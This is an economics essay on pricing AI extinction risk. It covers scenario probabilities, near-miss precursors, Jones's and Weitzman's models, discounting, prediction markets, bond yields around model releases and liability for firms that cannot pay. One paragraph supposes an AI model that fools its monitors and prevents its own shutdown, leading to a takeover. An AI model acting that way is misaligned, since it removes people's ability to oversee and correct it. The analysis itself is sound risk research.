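Analysts can break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each one. The result depends heavily on these estimates, and few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance when the step has never happened. If a scenario has six steps and each has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole chain is about 5%. At 80% per step it is 26%, and at 40% it is 0.4%.

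Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate the scenarios' probabilities and costs, in repeated rounds. They take the idea from America's terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Insurers can do this because they know which buildings and workers they cover. They don't have to estimate how likely the bomb is, which is harder.

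Analysts can check a scenario by comparing the estimates of independent teams and by testing individual steps. In a RAND test of the bioweapon scenario, published in 2024, groups planned an attack, some with help from an AI model, and the model made little difference. This was useful evidence about the planning step, but only for the models of that time. Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence, because the teams may all have overlooked the same danger.

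Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of an accident partly from near misses, which they call precursors. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised what was wrong in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so the fuel was undamaged. Eighteen months later the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half of the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now searches operating records for such events. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

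Testing safeguards separately can take far fewer trials than testing the whole system. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take three million clean trials, but about 300 clean trials of each safeguard would support the one-in-100 figures. But the failures may not be independent. If one in 100 failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also defeats the other two, the chance of disaster is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

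It is especially doubtful that safeguards on AI would fail independently. The safeguards might be training that makes a model unwilling to do harm, monitoring that catches it if it tries, and the ability to shut it down. A model clever enough to fool its monitors may also be clever enough to prevent the shutdown. Nuclear analysts can compare their calculations with real meltdowns, but nobody can test whether humanity would regain control from a far more capable AI without risking a permanent loss of control. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that there is no room for trial and error because people could not correct the AI after a takeover.

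AI companies' disclosures of incidents in 2026 are the closest thing the field has to precursor records. An incident report can prove that a kind of failure is possible, even if a developer says it can't happen. A good report also identifies which safeguard failed and which one stopped the harm, so engineers know what to fix.

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, we need to know the number of runs, since 20 incidents in 20,000 runs would be much worse than 20 in 20 million. We also need to know how hard each company looked for incidents, because a company with good monitoring will find more than a careless one and may appear more dangerous. If companies published both, outsiders could estimate how often the early safeguards fail. They would still have to guess how often such a failure would go on to kill everyone.

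## What avoiding extinction is worth

To calculate the expected harm from extinction, we need the size of the loss as well as a reliable probability. The example project valued the loss at $10 million for each of the 8 billion people alive today. Economists derive the $10 million figure from much smaller risks, and the total leaves out everyone who might be born later.

The welfare formula covers later years too. Extinction at time τ sets its survival term to zero for good, at a cost of

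L = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt, taken over every year after τ

and a probability δ of extinction has an expected cost of δL. But L is measured in wellbeing, and nobody can observe that directly. Economists usually work backwards from what people pay for safety.

### From small risks to a price per life

The $10 million value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one of them. This does not mean that any of them would accept $10 million to die. Economists estimate the rate from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay.

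In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this rate to extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. The $100,000 is a single sum that buys perhaps 40 more years of life, so people could spread the cost. Over 20 years, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

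Jones compares this with COVID, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He acknowledges little reason to think 4% was the right amount. But the comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, at least when they can see the danger and staying at home protects them personally.

### How much of the risk can money remove?

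A large willingness to pay doesn't justify large spending unless the spending works. In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on safety, consumes the rest, and then survives with probability 1 − δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where V is the value of the life that follows and β discounts it. The risk depends on spending as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

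Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, N is the number of people paying, and α is the effectiveness of their spending. Spending doesn't change the first term, and the second shrinks towards zero as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline values a life at $10 million, about 180 times a year's consumption of $56,000, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

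Jones varies these assumptions one at a time. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount to spend falls to 5.9% of GDP, and if the initial risk is 2%, it rises to 23.2%. He also runs 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is small or hard to reduce.

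These figures come from a draft dated March 2025 and appear far too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy arises because the model counts ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost.

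If we count all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The first dollars spent are the most effective, and even they buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety each. Most of the simulations would also give zero. The corrected model gives 15.8% of GDP again if the initial risk is 10% instead of 1%. At 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, it gives about 8%.

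Jones's broader claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, may still be right. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $2.9 trillion, so it would pay for itself if it cut the risk from 1% to just over 0.9%. To do that, the spending would have to be two or three times as effective as Jones's baseline assumes. The first few billion dollars might achieve far more than his smooth curve allows. Nobody has measured how effective the spending is, so its effectiveness is more uncertain than the value of life.

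### Why the value can't rise in a straight line

Multiplying $10 million by the probability of death is a workable estimate of what people would pay to avoid a small risk. For a 10% risk it gives $1 million, which most people don't have. As people pay more they get poorer, and each further dollar is harder to give up.

Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a utility function that takes account of this. Let λ be the value of a life as a multiple of consumption, and q the probability of death. With a standard degree of risk aversion, the largest share of consumption that a person would pay to remove the risk is

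λq / (1 + λq)

The straight-line rule would give λq. Weitzman's function also gives the compensation a person would demand for accepting the risk. The table uses his rough estimate of 100 for λ.

| Risk of death | Straight-line value | Most a person would pay | Least a person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% of consumption | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 33% | 101% |
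| 1% | 100% | 50% | No sum is enough |
| 5% | 500% | 83% | No sum is enough |

The objection to the straight line is correct for large risks, but the value is still very high, and the one-in-a-million project is unaffected. Jones's model, which already accounts for the curve, gives 15.8% of GDP for the baseline, while his straight-line approximation gives 40%.

The last column matters more for policy. In Coase's example, the herd was the same size whether the farmer or the cattle-raiser held the legal right. With a 1% risk of extinction, whether the project goes ahead depends on who holds the right, even if bargaining costs nothing. If people have a right to be safe, no developer can buy it from them, because in this function even unlimited wealth adds too little wellbeing to make up for the risk. If the developer has the right to proceed, people can offer at most half of their consumption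 to stop the project.

### When a planner would refuse the technology

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about humanity as a whole. A benevolent planner can keep the economy growing at 1.75% a year or hand over control to an AI that raises growth to 30%. The AI will kill everyone immediately with probability p, and otherwise everyone enjoys the growth forever. If W₀ is welfare without the AI and W_A is welfare with a safe one, the planner accepts the gamble when

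(1 − p)W_A > W₀

How much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for explosive growth depends mostly on θ, the planner's aversion to risk. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about one in 87,000 if θ is 2. When θ is 1, wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, so explosive growth can justify a large risk. Wellbeing approaches a ceiling when θ is above 1, so making rich people thousands of times richer improves their wellbeing only slightly.

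Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which fits most studies of individual behaviour. At that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk of extinction kept rising as consumption grew, the planner would in effect never accept.

But these refusals also depend on the assumed value of life today. In the utility function, a life at some minimum level of consumption is worth nothing, and the tables match a starting consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth over 400 times a year's consumption. The usual value of $10 million for a life with 40 years remaining implies only about 4.5 times. With that lower value in the same formula, the planner would accept a risk of about 20% instead of 0.28%. The result is therefore much weaker support for refusing the technology than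 it first seems, unless humanity's survival is worth far more than people's own choices about safety imply.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption the planner would give up to make the AI safe. They use a θ of 1 because higher values give even larger answers. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. At 30% growth, consumption doubles every 2.3 years, so this would only delay reaching each level of consumption by about seven years.

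### The dismal theorem

The discussion so far has assumed that the loss from extinction is large but finite. Weitzman's 2009 paper is best known for a result he called the "dismal theorem", in which the expected loss from a possible catastrophe has no limit. He was writing about climate change, and his argument concerns consumption falling towards zero.

It begins with how little we can learn from limited evidence. Let y be the logarithm of consumption about two centuries from now, relative to today's. Suppose y follows a bell curve, but we don't know how wide the curve is and have only n observations from which to estimate it. A sensible forecast has to average over many possible widths, including some very large ones. The averaged curve has a "fat tail", which means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. Far from the centre it is proportional to

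1 / |y|^(n + k)

where k reflects what we knew before seeing the data. If we knew the width, the tail would shrink much faster.

Weitzman next assumes that people are averse to risk in the way most economic models assume. If C is consumption and η is the degree of risk aversion, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η). With η at 2, a person whose consumption falls to a tenth values an extra dollar 100 times as much. Finally, nothing stops consumption from getting arbitrarily close to zero. The average value of an extra unit of future consumption is then

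E[C^(−η)] = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy = ∞

where f(y) is the fat-tailed forecast.

To see why, suppose that n + k is 10 and η is 2. Compare a future in which consumption is a hundred-thousandth of today's with one in which it is a ten-billionth. The second is about 1,000 times less likely, but an extra dollar there is worth 10 billion times as much. If we double the number of zeros again, to 20, the probability falls by another factor of about 1,000, while the value of a dollar rises by a factor of 10²⁰. More data would make the probabilities fall faster, but the value of a dollar would still eventually rise faster than they fall.

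Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything today for a small but guaranteed amount of future consumption, which Weitzman didn't recommend. He argued that economists shouldn't discard the worst outcomes merely because their probabilities are small and vague, since that vagueness fattens the tail. He combined 22 climate studies to estimate a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called "unbelievably crude". Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

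### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs special assumptions. He considers a simpler case in which the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k. The average value of an extra dollar is then finite as long as

η < k + 1

It is finite when η is 2 and k is 1.5, even though the tail is fat, but infinite when η is 3.5 and k is 1. Weitzman's tail is fatter than any of these because it applies to the logarithm of consumption, which puts much more probability on consumption close to zero.

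Nordhaus also thinks Weitzman's utility function is unrealistic. Suppose we could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under that function, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive, so the loss from zero consumption must be finite.

His third point is that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing we do could prevent the worst outcomes, they have no effect on which policy is best, however bad they are. This is a good reason not to conclude from an infinite expected loss that we should spend without limit.

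Nordhaus then looks at past collapses in consumption and finds that the tail of their distribution isn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is weaker evidence, because the record includes only disasters that people survived, and we can't learn much from it about the probability of one that kills everyone.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2010) accepts that the tail may be fat but limits how much an extra dollar can be worth. Because zero consumption usually means death, he suggests that the limit might be the value of a statistical life, or a large multiple of it if future generations would be lost too. The expected loss is then finite whatever the shape of the tail.

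### A finite answer that depends on the value of life

Weitzman's paper sets a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and calculates it from the value of life. With η at 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, where λ is the value of a life divided by annual consumption. The minimum is therefore about 1% of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times.

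We can combine this minimum with Pindyck's example, in which a temperature rise of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of today's. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast, both with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The table shows the average value, before discounting, of an extra dollar in the future relative to $1 today.

| Value of life (λ) | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
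| 6 | $11 | $9 |
| 100 | $13 | $63 |
| 1,000 | $13 | $298 |
| No limit | $13 | Infinite |

The first row illustrates Pindyck's main point, that a fat tail alone doesn't determine how much to spend. When the limit is low, the thin-tailed forecast can justify more spending than the fat-tailed one because it assigns more probability to moderately bad outcomes.

The next two rows support Weitzman. A finite value of life makes the answer finite, but with a fat tail the answer still depends on that value, rising almost fivefold when the value rises tenfold. Weitzman says that λ should represent something closer to the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, and that we have little idea how large that is.

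Extinction as defined here is simpler than Weitzman's problem. Once everyone is dead, consumption can't fall any further, and the expected loss is δL, the probability of extinction times the loss if it happens. If L is finite, so is the expected loss, and eliminating a one-in-a-million risk is worth a millionth of L. The remaining question is how many future years and people to count in L.

### Discounting and people not yet born

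The discount rate ρ reduces the weight of later wellbeing. At 1% a year, wellbeing a century from now counts 37% as much as wellbeing today, and at 3% it counts 5% as much.

Economists often use a higher rate for money, because people in the future will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less. The usual formula is

r = ρ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption. With ρ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2%, the rate is 5%, and $1 million of damage in 200 years is worth about $45 today. Using that rate for lives while keeping their price at $10 million would be a mistake. Richer people also pay more to stay alive, and in the welfare formula this cancels the ηg term. Only ρ remains.

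The table applies several values of ρ to the one-in-a-million project. It assumes that a new generation of 8 billion people arrives every 30 years and that each life is worth $10 million before discounting.

| Who counts | Discount rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | – | $80 billion |
| Everyone, including future people | 3% | $135 billion |
| Everyone, including future people | 1% | $310 billion |
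| Everyone, including future people | 0.1% | $2.7 trillion |
| Everyone, including future people | 0% | No limit |

The project's gain was $10 billion, so it fails in every row. A project that gained $200 billion would pass in some rows and fail in others.

Someone who thinks that only existing people can be harmed would stop at the first row, because on this view people who are never born lose nothing. If a good life matters equally whenever it is lived, there is no reason to discount wellbeing. The Stern Review, a report on climate change for the British government, took nearly that position and discounted wellbeing at a rate close to zero.

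If the discount rate were exactly zero and humanity could last forever, L would be infinite, and any reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth any finite cost. Allowing for other dangers can keep L finite because, as Growiec and Prettner point out, a constant yearly chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a discount rate. The 0.1% row therefore also describes someone who doesn't discount wellbeing but thinks that humanity has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying out each year from other causes.

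If we add up everyone's wellbeing, population growth at a rate n lowers the effective discount rate from ρ to ρ − n. Growth of 1% a year would therefore cancel a discount rate of 1%. A planner who cares about average wellbeing would not make this adjustment.

Counting future people usually strengthens the case for spending on safety. Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each newborn's life at twice that of an average living American. This triples the value at stake and raises his baseline figure for safety spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With ten years of costs included, the figure rises from zero to about 2.7%.

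A lower discount rate has a less obvious effect on whether to build a dangerous technology, because future people would also enjoy its benefits. In Growiec and Prettner's results, lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88% when θ is 1, but reduces it from 0.28% to 0.08% when θ is 1.5. When θ is 1.5, people eventually get close to the ceiling on wellbeing even with slow growth, so a patient planner gains little from getting there sooner.

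Weitzman regarded the debate about discounting as secondary because the expected loss is infinite at any discount rate if the value of an extra dollar has no limit. Setting a limit makes the loss finite, so the discount rate matters again, along with the value of life.

### Several catastrophes at once

All of these calculations treat one catastrophe as if it were the only one. In an example from Pindyck, society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid a climate catastrophe, and the same to avoid each of 11 other threats, such as nuclear terrorism and a highly contagious virus, if it considered each one alone. Those payments would total 120% of GDP. Society can't pay that, so its willingness to pay to avoid each threat must fall when it considers them together.

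Pindyck also identifies an opposite effect. If other catastrophes are likely to make us poorer, a further loss from climate change would hurt more, so preventing it is worth more. He expects the strain on the budget to outweigh this effect unless there are only a few threats.

Ian Martin and Pindyck developed the argument in a 2015 paper, *Averting Catastrophes*, which showed that society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if the benefit of preventing each one, taken alone, exceeds its cost. Comparing costs and benefits one catastrophe at a time can therefore give the wrong answer.

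Under Weitzman's utility function, removing any one extinction threat can be worth the cost even when removing all of them is not. Suppose there are 12 independent threats, each with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, and that removing any one of them costs 20% of today's consumption. If λ is 100, people would pay up to 33% to remove a single threat, so removing any one of them is worthwhile on its own. But removing one threat leaves people with 80% of their consumption, removing two leaves 60% and removing three leaves 40%. The best choice is to remove two threats and leave the other ten. Removing three would leave people slightly worse off than removing none.

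Extinction risks also interact because people can die only once. If one danger has a 50% chance of killing everyone next year, removing another that would strike the year after is worth half what it would be without the first. A regulator who valued reducing AI risk without considering pandemics or nuclear war could therefore set the figure too high or too low, even with the right probability and the right value of life.

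## Why a payment due after extinction has no value today

A contract that pays out after extinction is worth nothing today, however likely extinction is, so we can't use its price to estimate the probability. A market estimate would be very useful, since the surveys and tournaments disagree so widely. When experts disagree about other probabilities, we can often look at a market instead. Election odds, for example, show roughly what people with money at stake believe.

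### What a dollar is worth when nobody is left

Take a contract that pays on a fixed future date, with the amount depending on what has happened by then. To value it, an investor lists the possible futures. For each one she multiplies its probability p by the payoff Y and by m, the value to her of a dollar in that future compared with a dollar today. The price is the total:

price = p₁m₁Y₁ + p₂m₂Y₂ + …

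This is the standard theory of asset prices. Normally m is above zero in every future, and it is higher in those where people are poorer. After extinction it is zero, because nobody is there to spend the money. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) makes this point formally, assuming that investors don't value payouts after humanity has gone. The extinction term in the sum is then zero whatever p and Y are. A promise to pay $1 trillion after extinction is therefore worth nothing today, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two.

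The assumption that a payment due after human extinction has no value today is hard to dispute. Even if an investor wanted her winnings to go to wildlife, no bank would be operating to pay them out.

Payments are unusually valuable after a catastrophe, unless it causes extinction. The table shows the value of a contract that pays $1 if a disaster with a 1% chance happens, as a fraction of the value of a guaranteed dollar on the same date. It assumes risk aversion of 2, as in Weitzman's examples, and a seller who can always pay.

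| What the disaster does | Value of a dollar afterwards | Price of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consumption unchanged | 1 | 1 cent |
| Halves everyone's consumption | 4 | 3.9 cents |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 100 | 50 cents |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 |

The price today of a payment due after a disaster rises with the severity of the disaster, but drops to zero if nobody survives to collect it. For the same reason, nobody would buy insurance against extinction, and a developer who forfeits a deposit when everyone dies loses nothing he could have used.

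### A prediction market on extinction

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. A trader who puts the chance of the event at 20% would normally pay up to 20 cents for a share. But suppose the share pays out if humanity dies out within ten years. She loses her money if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't, so she shouldn't pay anything. She might hope to resell the share after some frightening news, but the next buyer would face the same problem.

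The market won't reliably show zero either. Someone who thinks the price is too high can sell yes shares, but he has to lock up the rest of each dollar for ten years. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest on deposits, selling is worthwhile only when a yes share costs more than about 32 cents. A few people buying for fun could hold the price at 5 or 20 cents, and nobody would have a financial reason to correct it.

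Contests that award points instead of money have a similar flaw. A forecaster who always puts the chance of extinction at 0% will have the best score for as long as anyone is alive to see it.

### How much of the harm reaches the share price

Shares have value today because they pay out in the futures where we survive. The firm with the one-in-a-million project is worth $1 trillion. If its shareholders know about the risk, the firm's value falls by a millionth, or $1 million, because the profits are that much less likely to arrive. That loss is 1/80,000 of the $80 billion in expected harm to everyone. The project also brings in $10 billion, so on balance the share price rises. The shareholders would gain from the project until the chance of extinction reached about 1%.

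By contrast, the project that might kill a million people lowers the firm's value by $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm, because it carries a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the whole firm in court.

Even the $1 million gives investors no reason to prefer another company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that extinction wipes out shares and bonds alike, so an investor who swaps shares in the dangerous firm for government bonds is no safer from that loss.

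The prospect of selling gives owners a reason to prevent future losses, but only those the buyer would bear. A farmer in his last season before retirement won't exhaust the soil, because a buyer can test it and would pay less for a farm where he would suffer poor harvests. Some argue that firms therefore take better care of the distant future than politicians do. But a buyer worried about extinction would lower his offer only by the value of his own lost harvests, and by nothing for the other 8 billion people.

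An investor would pay only slightly less for shares if extinction were far away. When investors discount steady profits at 5% a year, profits more than 50 years away make up about 9% of a share's value, so certain extinction in 50 years would lower its price by less than a tenth.

Investors seem to behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. In September 2026, *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) covered possible risk factors for the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings, now that fear of AI destroying humanity has become mainstream. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), published the same day, called the potential for an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". One possible reason is that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be extremely profitable if it didn't. We can infer little about investors' beliefs from their lack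 of worry, because shareholders who took a small risk of extinction seriously would have almost the same reason to buy as those who dismissed it.

### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist can gain from being right about extinction only if she gets the money before it happens, which she can do by borrowing. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and she thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity will die out within ten years. A sceptic who sees no danger lends her $100 for ten years. He needs at least $148 back, because his $100 would grow to that elsewhere. She sees only an 80% chance that she will have to repay, so she would agree to repay up to about $185, which is $148 divided by 0.8. If they settle on $165, both expect to gain. That repayment implies about a 10% chance of extinction, between his estimate of zero and hers of 20%.

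In practice, few pessimists should accept the bet. A pessimist whose savings earn 4% can spend $100 of them and give up only $148 in ten years' time, the same amount she would owe if she borrowed from a bank at 4%. The bet makes sense only for someone who has run out of savings and low-interest credit, and such a person is a poor risk for the lender. She also benefits from the money only if she spends it, so she won't have it when the debt falls due. If the sceptic thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will default, he needs a promised repayment of $185 to break even, and no repayment would leave both of them better off.

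Loans are also useless for measuring tiny risks. If the pessimist believed in a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the most she would repay would rise by about 0.015 cents.

### Saving less for a future you may not see

The cheaper way to bet on extinction is to save less and spend more now. If many people do this, lenders become scarcer and interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues argue that we could therefore look for fear of extinction in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. The formula used earlier to discount money gains one more term:

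r = ρ + δ + ηg

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction. As before, ρ is the discount rate on later wellbeing, g is growth and η is risk aversion. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year, which adds about 2.2 percentage points to the interest rate.

Faster growth also raises the interest rate, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and the 30% growth that some people expect from AI gives 31%. In this formula, 2.2 points of extra growth raise the rate as much as a 20% chance of extinction within ten years, which makes δ hard to measure from the rate alone.

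Share prices don't reliably distinguish extinction risk from expected growth, because both can lower them. Growth raises profits, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount those profits, and the average share price falls if η is above 1. (Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards, although their example is right.) Fear of a survivable catastrophe makes interest rates still harder to interpret, because it can lead people to save more for the hard times ahead, which pushes rates down.

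The best evidence on whether people save less when they fear the end of the world comes from the Cold War. The economist Joel Slemrod proposed that the threat of nuclear war shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to put off consumption. He tested this on the postwar American economy in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of saving.

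A later study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990), compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Private saving was lower where more people thought a world war was likely, after controlling for other influences on saving. A 10% increase in the share of people who expected war was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the saving rate.

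That seems too large. If an extra tenth of the population came to expect war and nobody else changed their behaviour, those people would have to cut their saving by about 41% of their income to produce such a fall. Perhaps fear spread well beyond the people who told pollsters that war was likely. But with only 19 countries, it is also quite possible that the more fearful countries saved less for some other reason the study didn't capture.

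Surveys of individuals avoid part of this problem because they compare people within one country. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and planned to save less relative to what they actually saved. This held after controls for demographic, economic and psychological differences. Chow and colleagues cite this study for the opposite result, apparently by mistake. The surveys can't show that fear caused the lower saving, but their results are consistent with Slemrod's comparison of countries.

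Nuclear war is an imperfect test because many people expected some survivors, and because it would destroy banks and houses as well as savers. Even someone who expected to survive might have seen no point in saving. Chow and colleagues cite research on ordinary mortality in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. But a person whose children will outlive him can leave his savings to them. Extinction removes that motive too, so its effect on saving should be stronger.

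### What interest rates show now

Chow and colleagues first published their argument online in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world within that time or markets were badly wrong.

They have since tested the part of the theory that concerns growth, using long-run forecasts and government bonds from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectations of growth by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point, on average across versions of the test. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. The part that concerns extinction can't be tested the same way because no similar forecasts of extinction exist.

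Real rates have risen a lot since 2023. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what markets would demand if they expected explosive growth soon. Ten-year yields kept rising, and *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase between late February and September was in real rates. The ten-year real yield had reached 2.92% by 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

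There are simpler explanations than fear of extinction. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises the demand for savings. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion of AI investment over five years, and also points to higher expected productivity and an oil shock related to Iran. Ordinary growth would be enough by itself. With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and growth of 2%, the formula gives 3% without any extinction risk.

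The formula does give an upper limit. If the whole 2.92% were compensation for the risk of extinction, the chance of extinction over ten years would be about 25%. So bond yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that extinction within ten years is likely. Smaller risks would be hard to detect in yields. Spread evenly over a century, the surveyed AI researchers' median estimate of 5% would add only 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate, even if it referred to extinction alone. The ten-year real yield rose by more than five times as much in one week of November 2026. A one-in-a-million yearly chance would add 0.0001 percentage points.

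### Bond yields around AI releases

Studying how yields change around AI news avoids some of these problems, because slow influences such as ageing populations barely change in a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If AI news made investors more hopeful about growth or more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen.

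Average yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. In a 2025 version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi had also found that yields fell.

To see whether this was luck, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates, adjusting for having tested many bonds at once. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates matched the result about 4% of the time. For 30 days the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence. The pattern was clearer when they used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to sort the releases. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

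In the simplest model, good news about AI progress therefore made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. An extreme outcome is one in which a dollar is worth nothing, either because humanity is extinct or because the world is so rich that money no longer matters. The average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

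Falling fear of extinction is unlikely to explain all of this. The perceived yearly chance of extinction would have dropped by 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.9% or more. But the ten-year real interest rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The other terms in the formula would have had to be negative, which would require people to expect consumption to fall or to be very uncertain about it.

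Andrews and Farboodi also base a test on the fact that money is worthless after extinction. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same date are both worthless if everyone is dead by then, so a change in the probability of extinction moves both prices in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. Around the releases, the ratio of the ordinary bond's price to the protected bond's rose for maturities of nine years or more. Something besides the chance of an extreme outcome must have changed, and the most likely explanation is lower expected inflation.

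Other economists have suggested ways yields could fall even if AI news is good for growth. The gains might go to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and save more. Or the gains might go to rich households, which save a large part of them. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, since the price of insurance against an American default mostly didn't respond to the releases.

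Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. The rise could mean that investors feared open models more, or that they expected free models to spread the gains from AI more widely and speed up growth.

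## Liability, and damages for near misses

A court could make a firm take into account the people its project might kill, which share prices and interest rates don't do. Under strict liability, the factory owner bought the safer valve because he would have had to pay for everything the boiler destroyed. Lawyers and economists have tried to give AI developers the same incentive. Their main difficulty is that a firm can't pay more in damages than it has.

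### Harm beyond a firm's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who does $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it were a $30,000 one. If he is neutral about risk and his assets y are smaller than the harm h, he picks the level of care x that minimises

x + p(x)y

instead of x + p(x)h, which is the total that matters to society.

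The valve in the factory example costs $20,000 a year and saves $90,000 a year for an owner who can pay the full $10 million. An owner with $1 million would save only $9,000 a year, so he wouldn't buy it. He would need about $2.2 million for the valve to be worth buying.

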